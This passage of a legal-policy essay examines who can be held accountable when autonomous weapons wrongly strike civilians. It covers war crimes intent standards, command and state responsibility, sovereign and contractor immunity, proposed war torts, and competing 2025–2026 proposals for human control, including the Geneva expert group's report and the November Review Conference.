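War crimes require a guilty state of mind. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who "intentionally" directs an attack at civilians, whether or not it hurts them. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that both words cover a user who sets a munition to target farmers, and one who launches a munition while practically certain that it will attack civilians. They say neither word covers negligence, which means failing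 to foresee a risk that a careful person would have foreseen.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means taking a foreseen risk without justification, is enough for criminal liability. The ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal interpret "wilfully" as including it. The Rome Statute generally requires that people mean to cause a result or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events", and many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Some think the Statute may still cover *dolus eventualis*, a continental European legal concept that means foreseeing a likely result and accepting it. Even where recklessness is enough, prosecutors may not pursue a case. The committee that reviewed the attack on the train at Grdelica disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, but recommended no investigation.

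In the search-area version, the crew never opened the newer report, so it was at most negligent and committed no war crime under either treaty. If the crew had read the report and launched anyway to save time, a court might find it guilty under the Protocol but probably not under the Rome Statute. Skipping a precaution is not itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence of intent. People therefore have a legal incentive not to check for new information, which many national courts reduce by treating someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it.

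Liability is harder to determine when missions are repeated. In the earlier example of ten missions, the chance of wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle was 33% for each mission but 98% for all ten together. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who ordered all ten knew that the munitions would attack a civilian "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that each mission was a separate attack and that none was nearly certain to go wrong. The defence has the easier argument, because war crimes law usually looks at particular attacks. But under that argument, a commander could order a series of missions that was almost certain to flag a civilian vehicle wrongly, as long as the risk of each mission was acceptable on its own.

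In the veto version, the operator's liability depends on whether failing to stop an attack can be a crime in the same way as launching one, which is unsettled according to Bo and colleagues. The Protocol tells states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule. The question would matter for an operator who recognised the farmer after three seconds and let the strike continue. It hardly matters for one who was still trying to make out the tractor when the eight seconds ran out, because that operator had no criminal intent.

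National law sometimes goes further than international law. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. American military law punishes some negligent killings, and many armies can discipline a careless soldier without a trial. But soldiers who obey the law of war are immune from ordinary murder charges. The men who helped to shoot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, did not have this immunity, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three of them of murder. The court held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not have excused them, because they had no right to fire at any aircraft.

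### What people could have known at the time

Courts judge an attacker by the situation as it appeared before the strike, not by what investigators discover afterwards. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic. While retreating through northern Norway in 1944, he had his troops devastate the region because he mistakenly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him of this one because he had honestly believed the danger was real.

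An honest mistake about a target does not always protect someone from liability. Bo and colleagues report that some experts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. By that standard, the crew in the search-area version cannot rely on a three-week-old report when a newer one was available but unread. The planners of the Minab strike, who also relied on outdated information, have the same problem.

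The rule protects the crew in the training-data version. Nobody can expect a crew to recheck years of engineering, and Bo and colleagues hold that users may assume the people before them acted in good faith. The weapon's manual could weaken this protection. If the state's legal reviewers had cleared the munition only for areas without farm machinery, and the manual included that restriction, launching it over fields at harvest time would be evidence that the crew knew of the risk.

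In the veto version, an investigator should watch the video at its original size and speed, with the software's label on the screen, because a still image enlarged afterwards may show a farmer whom nobody could have recognised in eight seconds. Bo and colleagues also warn that automation bias and confusing screens can keep users from noticing a risk, which makes even negligence hard to prove.

### Why prosecutors can seldom reach the engineers

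In the training-data version, the engineers made their mistake in peacetime, when they chose the images four years before the fighting. War crimes law covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict, and that choice is only weakly connected with the war. A software update released during the war would be easier to connect with it.

A prosecutor would probably charge an engineer with assisting a crime rather than committing one, because a person can assist from far away and long beforehand. That charge would fail if the crew was careful and reasonably trusted the software, because there would be no crime to assist. The Rome Statute also requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other tribunals have asked only whether the helper knew the work would assist a crime and whether the work had a substantial effect on the crime. Even this lower standard is hard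 to meet when separate teams collected the images, labelled them and trained the network.

This outcome is fair for an engineer who made an honest mistake, but less satisfactory for one who saw the software confuse spray booms with gun barrels in a test and hid the result to protect a contract. That engineer knew about the danger, but the crew still committed no crime, and the engineer's purpose was to make a sale. A prosecutor would have to rely on national laws against fraud or manslaughter.

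### Commanders and machine subordinates

Commanders are criminally liable for their own orders, but they can also be liable for crimes they failed to stop. Under the Rome Statute's doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if forces under his or her effective control commit a crime that the commander knew or should have known about, and the commander fails to take reasonable measures to prevent it or have it punished. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the doctrine seems to avoid the problem of proving intent.

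Command responsibility does not apply in the tractor case because no subordinate has committed a crime, unless the munition itself counts as a subordinate. Some lawyers see a resemblance between autonomous weapons and soldiers, since a commander directs both without controlling their every act. But Bo and colleagues describe an objection that seems decisive, which is that a subordinate's crime requires intent or knowledge, and a machine cannot have either in the legal sense.

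Even if the law allowed a machine to count as a subordinate, a commander would need effective control over it to be liable. Under one proposal, commanders have that control as long as they constantly monitor the weapon and can correct or deactivate it. Perversely, a commander who launched a munition with a data link could then be liable for its strikes, while one who launched it without a link could argue that effective control ended at launch.

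Crootof considers rewriting the doctrine so that commanders would be liable if they had reason to know that a weapon tended to break the law and failed to take reasonable precautions. She rejects the idea because it would effectively make negligence a war crime. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and that prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none. She also thinks it would be hard to punish carelessness only when it involves autonomous weapons.

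Crootof overstates the first danger. A law could be limited to gross negligence, and she acknowledges that courts already apply a similar standard when they judge commanders for their soldiers' crimes. Her point about other weapons is stronger. A commander who ordered an artillery barrage based on the same outdated report would have been just as careless, and it would be odd to imprison only the commander who used the autonomous munition.

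### State responsibility without a guilty individual

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Fault does not have to be proved unless the particular obligation requires it.

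In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17. The court thought that those who fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It did not have to determine exactly who they were, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists. It also noted that Russia had taken no measures to ensure that targets were accurately verified. The same reasoning could apply to an autonomous weapon, although this missile was not one.

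Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that state responsibility already covers autonomous weapons. She imagines an automatic system guarding a military base at night. Villagers chased by fighters run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. If the commander has sentries check and they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, Pacholska thinks the attack may break no rule. If the system fires without such a check, the commander broke the law by using it that way, and the state is responsible because a commander's acts count as acts of the state.

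Pacholska's view of the sentries' mistake rests on a disputed reading of the rule of distinction. Some scholars think that a state breaches the rule whenever it attacks civilians, however reasonable the mistake. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule, and cites the positions of the United States, Israel and New Zealand. She also cites a 2005 decision in which a claims commission did not hold Eritrea liable for shelling that had destroyed Ethiopian civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. The decision supports her only modestly, because damaging civilian property by shelling is different from singling out a civilian by mistake. But she is right that the uncertainty about reasonable mistakes is older than autonomous weapons and applies equally to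 a human sentry.

The family's case is strongest in the search-area version. Regardless of what the principle of distinction requires, the crew had a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify its targets, and it could have opened the newer report.

In the veto version, the state would call the strike an honest mistake. The family's best answer would be that officers had already made a mistake by approving a procedure that gave operators eight seconds to recognise a tractor. If a longer interval or a rule to hold fire was feasible, those officers failed to take a required precaution, even if the operator did nothing wrong.

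In the training-data version, the engineers worked for a private company. Their conduct counts as the state's only if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopted their conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state is responsible only for its own failures, such as approving the weapon without a proper legal review. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct that review, but the United States is not a party.

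Governments also disagree about responsibility for technical failures. Bo and colleagues quote the American position that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions. Pacholska distinguishes mechanical breakdowns, which usually excuse the state, from design failures that reviewers overlooked, which may not. The lack of tractor images in the training data looks like a design failure, because the software worked as trained.

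Pacholska also considers future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation. If such a weapon passed its review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests, she thinks blaming the commander would be unfair. She suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for it. This would solve the problem of attribution but make a breach harder to establish, because on her reading the rule of distinction depends partly on the attacker's intent, and a weapon has no honest belief for a court to examine. The court would have to ask what some person believed, or accept that the rule has no mental element when a machine carries out the attack.

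State responsibility is also hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. The farmer's family cannot bring a case themselves. Their government would have to, and it might prefer to trade the claim for something else.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The family could instead sue for damages. The US federal government has waived part of its immunity from lawsuits, but not for claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime or from events in foreign countries. The courts of the farmer's own country may not be able to hear the case either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

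The manufacturer has its own defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. In the training-data version, the family could argue that the specifications were not precise enough, because they set a required accuracy but left the choice of images to the company. The company would also lose this defence in the case of the engineer who hid a test result.

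Another form of immunity might still block the claim. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some victims sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, reasoning that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people American forces fired on in combat, even by mistake. American courts have since disagreed about how far this protection applies when a contractor breaks the military's instructions.

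The families of the airliner's victims eventually received money through a case Iran brought at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled the case in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the families without admitting legal liability. By then the families had waited eight years, and they had depended on their government to pursue the case.

*Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that no legal theory or doctrine requires states' near-blanket immunity, that the policy reasons for it are inadequate, and that civilians should be able to sue. Removing immunity would help the family in the search-area version, where someone was clearly careless, but would help less in the veto version if nobody had been careless. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) points out that states owe civilians nothing for harm from lawful acts, and that civilians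 often go unpaid even after unlawful ones.

### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposes an international version, the "war tort", alongside war crimes. She argues that criminal law suits acts that society wants to eliminate, while tort law is better for useful but dangerous activities. She adds that people now call almost every terrible event in war a war crime, which suggests that a serious violation requires a wicked person behind it.

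Crootof (2016) defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible. Under that definition, the state might not be liable in the veto version, because it could argue that an honest mistake did not violate the law of war. Crootof (2022) proposes that states also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful acts. The family would then have a claim in all three versions without having to show who was at fault.

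Crootof expects mandatory compensation to make states more careful. If a data link cost $20,000 per munition and prevented one civilian death in every 50 strikes, an army would spend $1 million per death prevented. The link would lose money if the army owed nothing for each death or made a voluntary payment of $5,000. If it owed $2 million per death, the link would save money, because it would avoid an expected $40,000 in compensation per strike.

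If states had to pay for civilian deaths, a rich state could decide that some deaths were worth the price and budget for them, whereas it would have to obey a prohibition. Crootof answers that war torts would supplement war crimes rather than replace them. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that liability without fault would probably upset the existing balance of interests in the law of war. For instance, an enemy might place guns among farms to make every attack more expensive. That is a good reason to design the payments carefully, but the present rule leaves the whole loss with the farmer's family, who had the least control over the strike.

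States have so far preferred to set up claims bodies for particular wars. In December 2025, more than 30 states signed a convention to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which might one day hear claims from the families of the three people killed near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) objects that such bodies help only specific and politically popular groups of victims, and argues for a permanent system.

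### Is there an accountability gap?

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. This claim is narrower than the philosophers' responsibility gap because it concerns what courts can do rather than who deserves blame. The group argues that punishing individuals deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing the guilty condemned, and keeps victims from blaming a whole people. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the governments that also raised concerns about accountability at United Nations talks in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

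Others argue that existing law is good enough if armed forces record who decided what and when. Britain told the United Nations talks in 2018 that autonomous systems might even improve accountability, because their automatic recordings could give investigators better evidence. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo also disputes that mistakes in war must always leave a gap in accountability.

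Good records would help investigators. In the training-data version, they would need the list of training images, the test results, the legal review and any warnings in the manual. In the search-area version, they would need the date of each report, a log of who opened it, and the name of the person who drew the boundary. In the veto version, they would need the video as the operator saw it, the exact times, and the number of other alerts the operator was handling.

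Bo and colleagues warn that machine learning can hide why a weapon reached a particular result. An investigator may never learn why the network scored a spray boom as a gun barrel, but can still find out whether anyone tested it on tractors, so this is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A written scheme of who is responsible for what is more basic, because a log can show that nobody opened the newer report but not whose job it was to open it. Bo and colleagues found that states had said little about what such a scheme should look like for autonomous weapons.

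They also recommend routine administrative investigations, which can examine failures that are not crimes. Such an inquiry could discover that crews across the army were using old reports because the database did not show the reports' age. A prosecutor looking for one guilty person might miss that.

But records cannot turn negligence into a war crime or overcome immunity. Even with complete logs, courts might convict nobody and award the family nothing. Human Rights Watch is therefore right that there is a gap in criminal punishment and compensation. The gap in state responsibility is much smaller. Pacholska notes that the group's 2015 report accepted that this responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily". Much of the gap in punishment and compensation also exists for ordinary weapons, but autonomous weapons could widen it by replacing some deliberate human decisions with errors that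 nobody intended.

Access to the records may matter as much as their quality. Ukrainian experts could read the code of the drone sent to Zaporizhzhia, but an army that wanted to hide its choices could easily encrypt the code in its next drone. As of October 2026, the Pentagon was still withholding its report on the Minab strike, so the children's families had to rely on leaks.

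## At which stage proposed rules require human control

Governments, the Red Cross and scholars have proposed rules that specify in advance when a person must control an autonomous weapon. The proposals differ most on what a weapon may do after it loses its communications link. Suppose the crew over the valley launches its munition on a forty-minute search for tanks, and jamming cuts the link after twenty minutes. If an operator has already picked out a tank, nearly all the proposals would let the munition finish the attack, but they disagree about what it may do if it is still searching.

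The United States has a policy, Directive 3000.09. Two advisory councils proposed an approach to the Dutch government in 2015, and the ICRC has recommended treaty rules since 2021. The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini have set out a model in several papers. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote another for the group Article 36 in 2016. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a text.

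| Proposal | When people must exercise control | Munition that loses its link while searching |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | In design and use, at an "appropriate" level | May go on if officials approved it as an autonomous weapon |
| Dutch councils | By the time of launch | May go on |
| Red Cross | Before launch and during the flight | Must shut itself down |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | At the choice of each target | Must not strike |
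| Roff and Moyes | Before, during and after use | Depends on how well the crew can still foresee the attack |
| Geneva text | Across the weapon's life, directly or indirectly | Probably may go on if people could foresee and limit its effects |

### The American directive

The 2023 edition of the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the mission, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander who understands the weapon and decides where, when and why to use it may therefore have met this requirement before launch.

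The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Losing the link does not by itself require either, so a munition approved as an autonomous weapon could keep searching through its remaining twenty minutes, even as the scouts' count went out of date.

The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If they lose contact, they must not select targets that no operator has chosen. An army following this rule could not let a supervised drone select its own targets when the enemy jammed it, as some long-range drones in Ukraine may do. To allow that, the army would have to design the drone as an autonomous weapon and have it reviewed as one. The rule seems sensible because officials then decide before a battle what the drone may do if it loses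 contact.

Campaigners object that all of this is only policy. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asks for legally binding prohibitions and controls. The American government can rewrite its directive at any time, and the White House has already ordered a review. The word "appropriate" also gives outsiders little to check, because an official could apply it to eight seconds of an operator's attention or to none.

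### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Dutch councils, which advise on international affairs and on international law, accepted that people might be unable to stop an autonomous weapon after launch, and made this part of their definition. They argued that people would still be in a "wider loop" because they specify the targets' characteristics and decide to deploy the weapon. That decision includes choosing the weapon, planning the time and place of the attack, and estimating the harm to civilians.

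Under this approach, losing the link makes no difference, because the crew must already have exercised enough control before launch to do without it. An advantage is that commanders have to plan for jamming. If they counted on a veto instead, they might plan badly and then be unable to use it.

The best objection to the councils' approach is the ICRC's view that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. The approach therefore looks acceptable for a short flight over a place where little can change, but it is much harder to accept for a munition that searches for two and a half hours.

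### The Red Cross's limits and supervision

The ICRC's recommendations combine early and late control. Users would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and use the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

Under these rules, the crew could not launch its munition over the valley, because the scouts counted 20 civilian vehicles there. A lost link would matter mainly in emptier places, such as a desert or the open sea. If a munition lost contact there, its crew could no longer deactivate it in time, so the munition would have to destroy or neutralise itself. The recommendations are not entirely clear about how quickly. Read strictly, they require the munition to break off its search at once, but one could argue that a munition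 with two minutes left may finish.

The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence sets off or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons. Such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of them.

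Earlier drafts of the Geneva text also included the ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature. The restriction was no longer in the text by July 2026, and the ICRC asked the negotiators to restore it.

Russia opposes new restrictions of this kind. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records its delegate saying that there were no convincing arguments for them and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The delegate gave no example, but Wood's command centre case is one, because a ban on weapons that target people would leave the commander with the deadlier bomb. This is a serious objection to a complete ban but not to supervision, since an operator watching the drone's video might prevent some of its mistakes.

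### Direct control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person must by default choose each target, either unaided or from options that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, and anyone who wanted one would have to justify it. Sharkey accepts the same two forms of control, while the Dutch councils were willing to give up human control at this stage.

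Missile defence is the clearest case for an exception, because a ship's crew cannot study every incoming missile and the system attacks only objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the software select the targets under the supervision of a person who can veto an attack.

The proposed rules require human control for three reasons. A person can stop a malfunction from becoming a disaster, can be held to account for the strike, and ensures that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. An operator who has lost the link to the munition cannot stop a malfunction or choose a target. So if the link failed while the munition was still searching, it would have to hold fire, whatever the crew had approved before launch. It could still attack a tank that the operator had chosen before the link failed.

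The main objection is that the rule gives an advantage to the side with the better jammer. India's delegate told the same United Nations meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". A country under invasion might well refuse to give up every strike that the enemy could jam. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that states may agree on further exceptions. But every exception for heavy jamming would remove human control where fighting is heaviest, so the default might apply only to the easier missions.

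The missile-defence exception carries its own risk, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

### Control before, during and after use

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, call for human control before, during and after a war. Before it, states have to build predictable, reliable and transparent technology, test it and train people to use it. During the war, users need accurate information about the weapon, its target and the surroundings, and the ability to act in time. Afterwards, someone must be accountable for what happened.

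Roff and Moyes insist on human control over individual attacks, so good work at one stage does not excuse bad work at another. They worry that without this requirement, a commander might treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack and approve it with a single decision. The commander knows less about any particular strike as the search covers a larger area and lasts longer.

This makes the answer for a lost link depend on the circumstances. A munition with two minutes of flight left over an empty stretch of road may still be under adequate control, because the crew knows nearly everything that could happen. It is not under adequate control if it has two hours left and refugees are on the move. Designers would have to prepare for both cases, for example by having the munition compare the time since its last contact with a limit the crew had set.

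The United States has objected to such standards. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation said in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. It added that states disagree on what "meaningful human control" and similar phrases mean, and that combining them would only leave more room for different interpretations. It preferred to spell out what existing law requires. The complaint about vagueness is fair, though "appropriate levels of human judgment" is not much more precise.

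### What the Geneva experts agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first expert meeting to 2014 and the decision to set up a formal group to 2016. The group's last mandate was to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

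The report first describes which weapons it covers. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A few hours before the group adopted the later wording, the chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to consider a weapon's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore cannot exempt a munition from the rules by saying that it was built mainly for use with an operator.

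However, a weapon can fall outside the rules when a human chooses its target. The description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as, in the chair's example, a particular formation they had identified. The rules do apply if people specify only a class of target, such as tanks, and the weapon finds its own targets within that class. They therefore cover the crew's munition during its ordinary search, but not when it finishes an attack on a tank that an operator chose before the link failed.

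The exclusion has the same weakness as the American definition, because the chair did not explain whether a formation still counts as the chosen group after its tanks scatter. An army that wanted to avoid the text could describe its targets as a formation and say little about how long they remain one.

The report also requires human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Türkiye went further, stating for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The other states have not adopted this interpretation, but a text that allows indirect control can hardly require constant direct control.

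A searching munition that lost contact could therefore probably carry on if the crew had set suitable limits beforehand. The July draft would have banned using an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. France's delegate said the adopted report contains clear prohibitions, so some limit of this kind seems to remain. But France listed restrictions on weapons changing their own mission parameters among the subjects left for later. Such restrictions would matter a good deal for a munition out of contact, which might otherwise extend its own search when it found nothing.

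Under the proposed rules, responsibility covers the weapon's whole life, from design and testing to accountability after its use. A late change weakened this part of the text, which would now ensure only that a weapon "can be understood", not that people understand it. In the meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said the change was made because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon. The new wording might therefore be satisfied by a clear manual, even if the crew had not read it.

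The chair also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

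The campaigners object mainly to what the negotiators left out. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that the talks had come to focus so much on compliance with existing law that they risked neglecting the wider importance of human control. It also criticises the lack of a ban on weapons that target people. On this view, it would be wrong to use a munition that seeks out soldiers after losing its link to its operator, even if it never hit a civilian.

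Türkiye, by contrast, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and it does not want the group's work to become the basis for a treaty. The United States, which had strongly criticised the vocabulary in 2025, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It may have found them easier to accept because they tie both to existing law.

### The autumn of 2026

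The report left the next step to a Review Conference of the Convention in November. Before the conference met, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolution received 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and the ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

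A year earlier, the committee had approved a more cautious resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly adopted that resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), in December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support has stayed very broad while the request has become firmer. Assembly resolutions are not binding, though, and a state can vote for negotiations without wanting a strict treaty.

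In Geneva, a few states could block the majority because the Convention's parties decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

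The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument within two years. Its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

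Until 2028, each state will probably keep deciding for itself, within existing law, what its weapons do when they lose contact. The new mandate is better than more open-ended discussion because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But campaigners had asked for a treaty within one year, and the fighting in Ukraine has changed drones considerably in less than a year.

Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and requires a conference to negotiate it if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. But some of the 66 may not want to proceed against the wishes of the United States and Russia. South Africa wants negotiations but has stressed that the Convention's strength lies in bringing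 all states together. A new protocol would not bind the main producers of autonomous weapons if they refused to join it.
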